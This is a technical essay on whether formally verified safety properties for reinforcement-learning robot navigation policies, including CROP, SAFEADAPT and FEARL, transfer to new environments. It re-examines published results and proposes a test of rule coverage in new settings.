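Measured safety is less likely to carry over to another environment, because it depends on how often the robot encounters the inputs that its network gets wrong. Suppose the network makes the robot crash in one out of ten narrow doorways and nowhere else. In a hall where the robot passes through a narrow doorway once in 100 runs, it crashes in one run in a thousand. In an office with five narrow doorways per run, it crashes in 41 per cent of runs, although the network and every verdict about it are the same.

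### The argument for the rule

Whether the rule itself carries over is a question about the world, and no check of the network can answer it. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Each input still measures the same thing on the same scale.
2. The machine still moves in the same way when it takes a given action.
3. Whether an action causes harm depends only on the action and on what the sensors report at that moment.
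4. The pre-conditions cover the dangers of the new place.

If the first three are true, an action that causes a collision at certain readings in one room will cause one at the same readings in any other room, because nothing else about the room matters. The fourth is about whether the rules are enough, since a true rule doesn't protect against a danger it doesn't describe.

In the CROP paper, Marzari and colleagues argue for collecting properties automatically because hand-written ones assume precise knowledge of the task, such as the shape of the obstacles, whether they move, and the robot's size and speed. A collected property depends on the same facts, because they determined which actions ended in a crash. These are therefore the facts to check before reusing either kind of property in another environment.

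### A reading with a new meaning

On a scale where 1 stands for 3.5 metres, a reading of 0.05 means 17.5 centimetres. With a sensor of twice the range, also scaled from 0 to 1, 0.05 means 35 centimetres, so the rule forbids some harmless steps. With half the range, 0.05 means less than 9 centimetres, so the rule no longer applies at distances where the robot can't avoid the wall. The second error is far worse, and verification will not reveal either.

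The remedy is to state the rule in metres and convert the new sensor's output to the old scale before it reaches the network. Whether the rule holds then also depends on the conversion being correct. For example, a glass door that returns no laser pulse may look like open space.

### A faster machine

Speed affects the rule through the distance that the robot needs to stop. At speed $v$ and constant braking $a$, that distance is

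$$D = \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

so doubling the speed quadruples it. A threshold of 0.05 that came from the stopping distance would have to rise to 0.20, and the old rule would cover only a quarter of the dangerous interval. For a robot that can stop dead after each step, like the one used by Amir and colleagues, only the length of the step matters. Doubling it from 5 to 10 centimetres would move their threshold from 0.185 to 0.235.

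The premise can fail even if nobody modifies the robot. A wet floor that halves the braking force doubles the stopping distance, and a heavy load could have a similar effect. Marchesini and colleagues set their threshold by measuring the distance needed to turn away at full speed, so it is specific to their robot on their floor.

A rule that is too cautious for a new environment is less harmful than one that is too permissive. On a slower robot, for example, the old rule is stricter than necessary but still prevents the collision. A designer who expects to reuse a network could therefore set the interval for the fastest robot and the slipperiest floor, though the rule would then block some safe steps everywhere else.

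### An obstacle that moves

A single lidar scan gives the distance to an obstacle but not its speed. Suppose the obstacle approaches at speed $w$. The robot takes $v/a$ to stop, during which the obstacle covers $wv/a$, so the gap must be at least

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{wv}{a}$$

for the robot to stop before they touch. If the obstacle moves as fast as the robot did when it began to brake, the required gap is three times the ordinary stopping distance, and 0.05 becomes 0.15. Even then the obstacle may run into the stationary robot.

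In the opposite case, the rule is too strict. If the robot follows a person who walks away at the same speed, the gap never closes, so driving forward is harmless even at a reading that would lead to a collision if the obstacle were a wall. The readings are the same in both cases, so no rule about a single scan can separate them.

Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that moving obstacles make the navigation problem partially observable. Their full-circle scan doesn't measure an obstacle's speed. Adding the previous scan as an input would help, because the difference between the two scans shows how fast the gap is closing. But the rule would then need a threshold that depends on both scans, and a box with one interval per input can't express that exactly.

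### A danger outside every region

A robot trained among walls may move to a building with a staircase. A lidar that scans horizontally detects open space beyond the top step, so no collision rule applies, and the robot can drive over the edge while satisfying every property. The rules and the proof are still correct, but they only cover walls.

This is the hardest premise to test, because a designer has to think of a danger before looking for it. Checking a building against a list of hazards can reveal gaps that no analysis of the network would. Closing some of these gaps requires another sensor as well as another rule. For example, if the robot can't detect a drop, a rule strict enough to keep it safe at a staircase would also stop it in an empty corridor.

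### Obstacle ahead, or cell 7

All of this assumes that observations are *relative* to the robot, such as the distance to the object in front of it. Some agents instead receive an *absolute* position. In the version of Frozen Lake used by Anisimov and colleagues, the network receives only the agent's cell and a label for the current map, not the locations of the holes.

In a four-by-four lake with cells numbered 1 to 16, row by row, and a hole in cell 8, a property for this network would be "in cell 7, do not go right". If the hole moves to cell 11, directly below cell 7, the property forbids going right, which is now safe, and permits going down, which is now fatal. Cell 7, the move to the right and the agent's way of moving are unchanged, but the third premise has failed because the harm depends on a hole that the agent doesn't observe.

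The instruction "next to a hole, do not step towards it" still applies when the map changes. But a program needs the new map to turn the instruction into a list of forbidden moves, and that list will differ from the old one. If the agent had a sensor that reported holes in neighbouring cells, the designer could write the instruction as a property of the network's inputs, and that property would apply to the new map unchanged.

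### Details of the original accident

A relative observation can still contain a lot about one particular room. CROP's box around a failure places a narrow interval on each of the 23 inputs, including the readings behind the robot and the position of the target. If the robot hits a wall in a narrow corridor, the property also records the corridor's width, so it won't apply in front of the same kind of wall in a wider corridor.

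Merging removes only the details that happened to vary between crashes. Marzari and colleagues illustrate a merged property for a robot with five lidar sensors. The property requires a front reading of at most 0.06, which describes the danger, but also readings of 0.75 to 0.9 on the far left and 0.25 to 0.7 on the far right, which describe the room. CROP discards its list at the start of each episode, so it can merge only crashes from a single run, during which much of the room stays the same.

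The front-collision rule of Marchesini and colleagues restricts only the front reading, so it applies constantly in rooms of any shape. It is a much stronger claim than a collected box, and it depends on the designer being right about what causes the harm. A tight box is likely to remain true in a new building but may never apply there. The broad rule is therefore usually better for reuse, provided that somebody checks the causes again.

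### Training again in the new place

If an engineer retrains the network for the new environment, the old result no longer applies, because it was for different weights. A relative rule can still guide the training, and the engineer can rerun the check afterwards.

Frozen Lake tests by Anisimov and colleagues show how easily safety disappears. They trained ten networks on one map, then continued training them on another with the holes in different places. Afterwards the networks still chose safe actions in 88 per cent of the original map's safety-critical states, but on average only 10 per cent of their runs on that map were safe. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard method that penalises changes to important weights, raised these figures to 94 and 60 per cent.

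Their own method, SAFEADAPT, kept both at 100 per cent. It calculates an interval around each weight so that every network with weights inside these intervals acts safely on the first map. This is bound propagation with the weights varying instead of the inputs. After each training update, the program moves any weight that has left its interval back to the interval's nearest endpoint.

The networks trained with SAFEADAPT also reached the goal in every run on the second map, but the theorem guarantees only that the agent will remain safe if it returns to the first map. To get a guarantee for the second map, an engineer needs a list of its dangerous moves and a separate check.

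### Rules that hold whatever the camera sees

Robots may also use camera images and spoken or written instructions, which change far more between buildings than lidar readings do. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents a design called FEARL that keeps these inputs out of the rules. A large controller built on pretrained language and vision models processes the image and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers, the *context*, to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network chooses the action using the context and the safety sensor readings.

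Every number in the context lies between −1 and 1. The properties restrict only the safety sensors and must hold for every possible context, so they cover unfamiliar furniture, a misread instruction and a hallucinating controller. An engineer could replace the controller without repeating the check, as long as the small network stayed the same. The Turtlebot rule leaves the target interval free, and these properties do the same for everything the large model perceives.

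The indoor robot has 11 lidar rays, 18 degrees apart and numbered from left to right, and can turn left, turn right or drive forward. It has five rules:

| Rays that all read 0.2 metres or less | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3, on the left | turn left, forward |
| 4 and 5, ahead and to the left | turn left, forward |
| 5 to 7, ahead | forward |
| 7 and 8, ahead and to the right | turn right, forward |
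| 9 to 11, on the right | turn right, forward |

These rules use relative measurements in metres, so they are suited to use in another room. However, they don't cover every obstacle. A chair leg straight ahead may interrupt only ray 6, in which case none of the rules applies.

Like all one-step rules, they can also permit an action that causes a collision or leaves the robot with no permitted action. Suppose the robot faces a flat wall 0.20 metres from its sensor. Rays 5 and 7 meet the wall at an angle and read 0.21, so driving forward is allowed. One full step covers about 0.063 metres, which leaves the sensor about 0.137 metres from the wall. If the robot's body extends that far in front of the sensor, the permitted step causes a collision. If it doesn't, rays 4 and 8 now read 0.17, and the rules together forbid all three actions.

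The rules for the outdoor robot use its absolute position in a square workspace 16 metres wide. For instance, they forbid driving outwards in the last 2 metres before the right-hand edge. If someone moved the fence there inwards by 2 metres, the robot would hit it before any rule for that edge applied. The design alone doesn't make a rule portable; the designer also has to choose sensors that measure the danger directly.

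### What FEARL proves

Corsi and colleagues apply the term "provably safe" to the regions where the small network passes, but they estimate this by sampling. They use an extended version of ε-ProVe, aiming for at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume to violate a rule, with 99.99 per cent confidence. In the remaining regions, a runtime shield checks the robot's actions, as in the verification-guided shield described earlier.

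For indoor navigation, ε-ProVe certified 78.9 per cent of the input domain with one controller and 91.2 per cent with another. These figures are hard to interpret. Readings of 0.2 metres or less cover a fifteenth of a ray's three-metre range, so the five regions together fill just under 1 per cent of the possible lidar readings. In the other 99 per cent, no output from the network can break a rule. If the percentages refer to the whole domain, as the wording suggests, most of the uncertified part must be harmless inputs in boxes that the program didn't split finely enough.

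The paper also limits how often the shielded robot breaks a rule. With high confidence, the share of steps with a violation is at most

$$\rho\,\bar d\,\mu,$$

where $\rho$ is the permitted error of 0.005, $\mu$ is the certified share of the domain and $\bar d$ is the highest density with which the robot visits any part of it. If the robot visited all inputs evenly, $\bar d$ would be 1 and the limit about 0.4 per cent. But one version of the small network has 23 inputs. A robot that used only half of each input's range would have a density of at least $2^{23}$, or about 8.4 million, and the limit would be far above 100 per cent. The density also changes with the environment, so even a useful limit would not carry over automatically.

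To move to a real robot, Corsi and colleagues trained a version that navigates without a map and certified 77.1 per cent of its input domain. They reduced the sample to 100 inputs per box and reported 97.6 per cent confidence for the same 0.5 per cent error. By the usual calculation, a box with a 0.5 per cent error has a 61 per cent chance of passing such a test ($0.995^{100}$). Reaching 97.6 per cent confidence in even one box would require permitting an error of about 3.7 per cent.

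They then converted the real lidar's 1,080 readings, with a range of up to 12 metres, to the simulation's 11 rays and three-metre scale. This keeps the meaning of each input nearly the same, and the small network needed no new check. However, a ray with no valid reading counts as three metres of open space, so a surface that the lidar can't detect looks safe. Each reading is also an average over the last three to five scans, at about ten scans a second. At the simulated top speed of 0.25 metres per second, averaging five scans makes an approaching wall seem 5 centimetres further away than it is, a quarter of the 0.2-metre threshold.

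## What have tests in new environments shown?

Two 2023 papers, by largely the same researchers, include a test in a simulated arena that the robot had not seen during training. In both, robots trained with properties generated from their own failures had a lower average collision cost than robots trained with an ordinary cost penalty. But in the CROP paper, robots trained with hand-written properties alone did far worse than all the others.

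### Two tests in an unseen arena

Marchesini and colleagues tested the robot in an arena six metres square, larger than those used in training, with both fixed and moving obstacles in different shapes. The robot could again drive through the obstacles, incurring a cost. Marzari and colleagues ran a similar test for CROP. The table gives each method's mean and standard deviation, and both papers used ten training runs per method.

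| Training method | Goals, Marchesini and colleagues | Cost | Goals, Marzari and colleagues | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 | – | – |
| Cost penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
| Constrained PPO | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.1 ± 1.6 |
| Violation penalty, hand-written and generated properties | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 | – | – |
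| Violation penalty, hand-written properties | – | – | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 84.9 ± 28.6 |
| Violation penalty, CROP | – | – | 8.8 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.9 |

Costs can be compared only within each paper, because the two papers don't share a common scale. PPO with a cost penalty scored 25.5 in one test and 2.4 in the other, so CROP's 1.8 doesn't show that it is ten times safer than the method that scored 17.9.

In the test by Marchesini and colleagues, robots trained with the violation penalty incurred 30 per cent less cost than those trained with the cost penalty, and they reached more goals. The difference in cost is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Robots from constrained training incurred almost the same cost as those trained with the violation penalty, but reached only a third as many goals. Their cost per goal was 7.3, compared with 5.2 for robots trained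 with no penalty and 2.3, the lowest, for those trained with the violation penalty.

CROP's advantage over the cost penalty is less certain. Its average cost was 25 per cent lower, but the difference of 0.6 is only 1.8 times its standard error. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up about 9 per cent of the time. The difference in goals reached is smaller than its standard error. CROP's cost is also not clearly different from that of constrained training, although CROP's robots reached more than twice as many goals.

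### The conflict over hand-written properties

Hand-written properties had a cost of 84.9, which is 35 times that of the cost penalty. Marzari and colleagues write that CROP was safer than constrained training and the cost penalty, but they don't comment on the hand-written properties.

A single disastrous network can't explain the mean cost of 84.9. With ten networks and a standard deviation of 28.6, at most one can have had a cost as low as 2.4. A simple misprint is also unlikely, because the sampled violation figure for the same robots is just as anomalous, at 79.7 compared with 2.1 for the cost penalty. The robots weren't lost either, since they reached about as many goals as the others.

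The two papers differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Marchesini and colleagues | Marzari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance readings | 11 | 21, in a full circle |
| Actions | combinations of turning and forward speed | six, including standing still |
| Main hand-written properties | three | five |
| Extra property after each failure | yes | apparently not, except in CROP |

The extra property looks like the most promising explanation. In the CROP paper, the basic reward depends only on progress towards the target. With hand-written properties alone, the robot isn't penalised for a collision at readings outside all five regions, so it can learn to cut through obstacles there. Generated properties cover these collisions because they put at least one property around every failure. An arena with differently shaped obstacles could produce many more of the unpunished collisions.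 If so, the papers don't contradict each other, because the violation penalty that did well in one is a different method from the one that did badly in the other.

The training results weaken this explanation. Agents trained with penalties had average costs of about 5 among fixed obstacles and 12 among moving ones, so unpunished collisions can't have been very common during training. For the explanation to hold, they would have to be several times as frequent in the new arena.

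The robots may also have got stuck. If the cost signal repeats at every step a robot spends inside an obstacle, one long stay counts as dozens of collisions. Marzari describes this effect in his thesis for a different simulator, where the count depends on how long the agent stays in contact with a wall. Telling these explanations apart would require counting separate collisions and recording whether each began inside one of the five regions.

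Exact verification didn't predict cost in the new arena. After training, the robots with hand-written properties broke the five rules less than those with a cost penalty, but their cost in the arena was much higher. Marzari and colleagues claim that a lower violation value "directly maps into a lower cost", but their own test contradicts this. The results of Marchesini and colleagues fit the claim better. Their four methods rank in the same order whether judged by how often they broke the rules after training among moving obstacles or by cost in the new arena, although the two best are practically tied on cost.

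### A policy moved, not a specification

Testing ten networks per method shows how much the outcome varies between training runs, but not between environments, because each paper used a single test arena. The arenas were also new in only a few respects. The robot and its sensors stayed the same, so most of the conditions under which a rule should carry over were met by design. The results aren't given separately for networks trained among fixed obstacles and those trained among moving ones, although an arena with both would differ more from the first group's training environment.

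The tests show how well a trained policy performs in a new environment, but no property guided the robot while it drove there. CROP discards its boxes between episodes, so there was no collected specification to reuse there. The exact check against five hand-written rules doesn't depend on the arena.

Both papers report a violation figure for the test arena, but neither makes its unit clear. The figure is always a little below the cost in the CROP paper and always a little above it in the earlier paper by Marchesini and colleagues. This pattern would fit a running total of the violation penalty. CROP calculates the penalty only after a collision, and the penalty can't exceed 1, so the total can't exceed the cost, which counts collisions. The earlier paper also calculates the penalty near obstacles before any collision, so its total can be higher. If so, the figure largely counts the same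 collisions again and isn't independent evidence that the rules suit the new arena.

### The same rules in different colons

In one test in Marzari's thesis, a fixed set of rules applies in several environments. The agent steers a simulated camera capsule through the colon. The simulator has four colon models, based on CT scans, which differ in length and number of sharp bends. Marzari trained 5,000 networks on the hardest model, kept the best 300 and tested them on the others. Networks trained with ordinary PPO and with constrained PPO reached the end of every colon.

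The network receives the camera image as a four-by-four grid of brightness values and chooses whether to go straight or steer up, down, left or right. Its four safety properties are based on the wall looking brighter when the capsule is close to it. If all the squares along one edge of the image have a brightness between 0.8 and 1, and the rest are below 0.6, the network must not steer towards that edge. The rule doesn't depend on the shape of the colon, so a network that satisfies it does so in every colon.

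These rules describe the danger relative to the capsule, so they are good candidates for reuse. But their boxes leave gaps. An image with even one square between 0.6 and 0.8 falls outside all four, so a moderately lit fold on the right could stop the rule about a wall on the left from applying. The rules also depend on the lamp and on how strongly the tissue reflects, and a real colon with fluid on its walls might look bright from farther away. To compare colons, Marzari uses arrival and distance travelled, neither of which measures how many dangerous contacts the four rules would have covered.

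### Real robots and open water

Marchesini and colleagues and Marzari and colleagues also ran their networks on a real Turtlebot 3. Their simulator connects to the Robot Operating System, a common software framework for robots, so they could transfer networks trained in simulation to the robot. Both teams presented the results as videos. The CROP video compares robots trained with CROP to robots trained with hand-written properties in several difficult situations chosen by the researchers.

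A video of a chosen example shows that the robot can perform the manoeuvre, but not how often it fails. Researchers would need about 430 runs per method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the collision rate from 10 to 5 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The videos do indicate that the simulated sensors and actions are close enough to the real ones for the networks to work at all.

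Marzari and colleagues' 2025 journal article also includes real-world navigation, but its claim to outperform existing methods covers benchmarks and robot tasks together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of moving to a new environment. The 2025 work on barrier functions gives collision rates for a real Turtlebot, but it tested a control layer, which corrects the robot's actions, and not the training method.

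A 2025 overview by Marzari and colleagues gives figures for the same kind of layer on a simulated aquatic drone.

| Policy | Success without layer | Success with layer | Collisions without layer | Collisions with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 84.2% | 87.0% | 11.22% | 0% |
| PPO with a penalty | 89.7% | 96.7% | 0.007% | 0% |
| Constrained PPO | 84.0% | 94.0% | 0.001% | 0% |

The very small collision rates are probably fractions, equal to 0.7 and 0.1 per cent. If 0.007 is instead a percentage, it means one collision in about 14,000 runs. Either way, only plain PPO collided often enough for the layer to make much difference to safety.

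For plain PPO, the layer seems to have turned most collisions into runs that neither collided nor reached the target. If no run counts as both a success and a collision, the share that were neither rose from 4.6 to 13 per cent. The success rate rose from 84.2 to 87.0 per cent, a small increase compared with standard deviations of about 10 and 13 points. The other two policies improved more clearly.

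Marzari and colleagues describe the drone's task as navigation in an unknown environment, meaning that the drone has no map. The test waters did not necessarily differ from those used in training. Even so, the layer is the closest this line of work has come to carrying a specification from training into use, because the unsafe regions that a verifier mapped beforehand still apply while the drone moves.

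### Keeping old safety through new training

In the arena tests, the networks stayed unchanged in the new environment. SAFEADAPT, a method by Anisimov and colleagues, is for networks that an engineer retrains there. It uses the labels of unsafe pairs from the old environment to confine the weights to a region where every network chooses a safe action in each *critical* state, meaning one with at least one unsafe action.

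To find this region, the program needs a measure of safety that changes gradually as the weights change. "The top-ranked action is safe" is either true or false, so Anisimov and colleagues use the total probability that the network gives to safe actions. Suppose a state has $m$ safe actions. If their total probability exceeds

$$\frac{m}{m+1},$$

at least one of them has a probability above $1/(m+1)$, while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. The top-ranked action must then be safe. With two safe actions, the threshold is two thirds.

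Below the threshold, a higher total probability of safe actions can accompany a worse decision. If two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.40, the agent acts safely. If the safe actions instead have 0.38 and 0.23 and the unsafe one has 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the unsafe action is now the most probable.

Anisimov and colleagues use one threshold for all critical states, the highest that any of them requires. In a grid with four moves, one state with three safe moves raises the threshold to 0.75 for every critical state, even though 0.5 would be enough for a state with a single safe move. If a network always acts safely but falls short of the threshold, the method certifies no region and stops.

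If the network passes, the program puts an interval of half-width $\delta_i$ around each weight $\theta_i$ and makes the intervals as wide as it can. It maximises

$$\sum_i \log \delta_i,$$

which is equivalent to maximising the volume of the region, on the condition that bound propagation still proves the safety threshold for every network inside. If a weight of 0.80 has a half-width of 0.05 and an update during retraining raises it to 0.91, the program moves it back to 0.85.

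Anisimov and colleagues tested this in Frozen Lake and in Poisoned Apple, a five-by-five grid where the agent must collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. The table shows how the networks performed on the old layout after retraining on a new one. EWC stands for elastic weight consolidation.

| Game and retraining method | Old critical states with a safe choice | Safe runs on old layout | Average reward on old layout |
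|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, ordinary | 88% | 10% | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Frozen Lake, SAFEADAPT | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| Poisoned Apple, ordinary | 93% | 100% | 0.91 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 |
| Poisoned Apple, SAFEADAPT | 100% | 100% | 0.91 |

In Frozen Lake, each of the ten ordinarily retrained networks made safe choices 88 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of runs were safe. One mistake in eight critical states would give the first figure, and a single wrong decision on the route to the goal is enough to make every run unsafe. The 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.30, fits one network that was always safe and nine that never were. In Poisoned Apple, ordinary retraining also introduced mistakes, but the agent never reached the states where it would have made them.

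SAFEADAPT preserved the networks' safety better than their skill at the old task. In Frozen Lake, its reward of 0.90 means nine of the ten networks still reached the old goal, while the other avoided the holes but never reached the goal. In Poisoned Apple, the original networks scored 1.96 on the old layout and those retrained with SAFEADAPT scored 0.91, so the retrained networks probably collected only one of the two safe apples.

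In both games, networks trained with SAFEADAPT did as well on the new layouts as ordinarily retrained ones. On larger lakes of up to eight by eight squares, they remained perfectly safe on the old map and did slightly worse on the new one only at the largest size. The theorem doesn't guarantee good performance on the new task, because the certified region may not contain any network that can solve it.

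The original networks, before any retraining, are more informative about transfer. They were provably safe on the old Poisoned Apple layout. On the new layout, they collected all the safe apples but scored −0.04, whereas the retrained networks scored 0.96. Taking a poisoned apple lowers the score by exactly 1, so the original networks almost certainly took one in every run.

In Frozen Lake, the certificate can't cover any input from the new map, because the network's input includes a label for the current map and so differs from every input in the certified list. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states to future work. With relative observations, an engineer could try replacing the list with the pre-condition of a property, to certify a rule that also applies in the new place. The verifier's bounds would then be looser, because it would have to account for every input in the box as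 well as every network in the region.

### A direct test of transfer

None of these experiments fixes a set of properties in one environment and compares it with what goes wrong in another. The measurement itself is simple. Let $F$ be the unsafe state-action pairs behind the failures in the new environment, and let $H$ be a sample of harmless pairs from the same place. The two quantities of interest are

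$$C = \frac{\text{pairs in } F \text{ that the properties forbid}}{\text{pairs in } F}, \qquad O = \frac{\text{pairs in } H \text{ that the properties forbid}}{\text{pairs in } H}.$$

Here $C$ is the share of real failures that the old properties cover, and $O$ is the share of harmless actions that they rule out. If the properties covered 300 of 400 independent failures, $C$ would be 75 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. If they ruled out 600 of 20,000 harmless actions, $O$ would be 3 per cent.

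Researchers would need both numbers, because a rule that forbids everything covers every failure. They could compare three sets of specifications from the same training environment: broad hand-written properties, small boxes around single failures, and CROP's merged boxes. For CROP, the program would have to save the boxes before it empties its list. Researchers should finalize all three sets before looking at the new environment. The small boxes would probably forbid few harmless actions and cover few failures. It is not known whether merging raises coverage by more than it raises $O$, and this is probably the most useful open question for judging CROP as a source of specifications.

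The failures should come from agents that did not train with any of the properties under test. An agent that has learned to obey a property will mostly fail in situations the property doesn't cover, which would make the property's coverage look worse than it is. The program should count each collision once, however long the robot stays in contact. It should then restart the simulator, as in the braking example, to find the last decision that could have prevented the collision. The same restarts would identify harmless actions for $H$.

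A low value of $C$ could mean that the properties transfer poorly or that they were incomplete from the start, so the researchers would also need to test them in new arenas of the original type. Suppose the properties cover 80 per cent of failures in those arenas and 50 per cent in the new environment. The change of environment would then account for 30 percentage points of the shortfall, and the other 20 would come from gaps that were already there. Each further environment could change one thing, such as the robot's speed, the shape of the obstacles or the range of the sensor, and include at least ten different arenas. The variation between arenas would then show how much the result depends on the particular arena.

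Much of the software needed for these tests already exists. Marchesini and colleagues' environments let users randomise both the tasks and their physical properties. The colon simulator in Marzari's thesis has four fixed rules, four colons and a signal for every contact with the wall, so a first measurement of $C$ would require little new work.

High coverage wouldn't prove that the old properties make a robot safer, since a robot that avoids one forbidden action may choose another harmful one. To test this, the researchers could retrain two groups of agents in the new environment, one with the old properties as a penalty and one without, and compare how often each group collides and reaches its goals.
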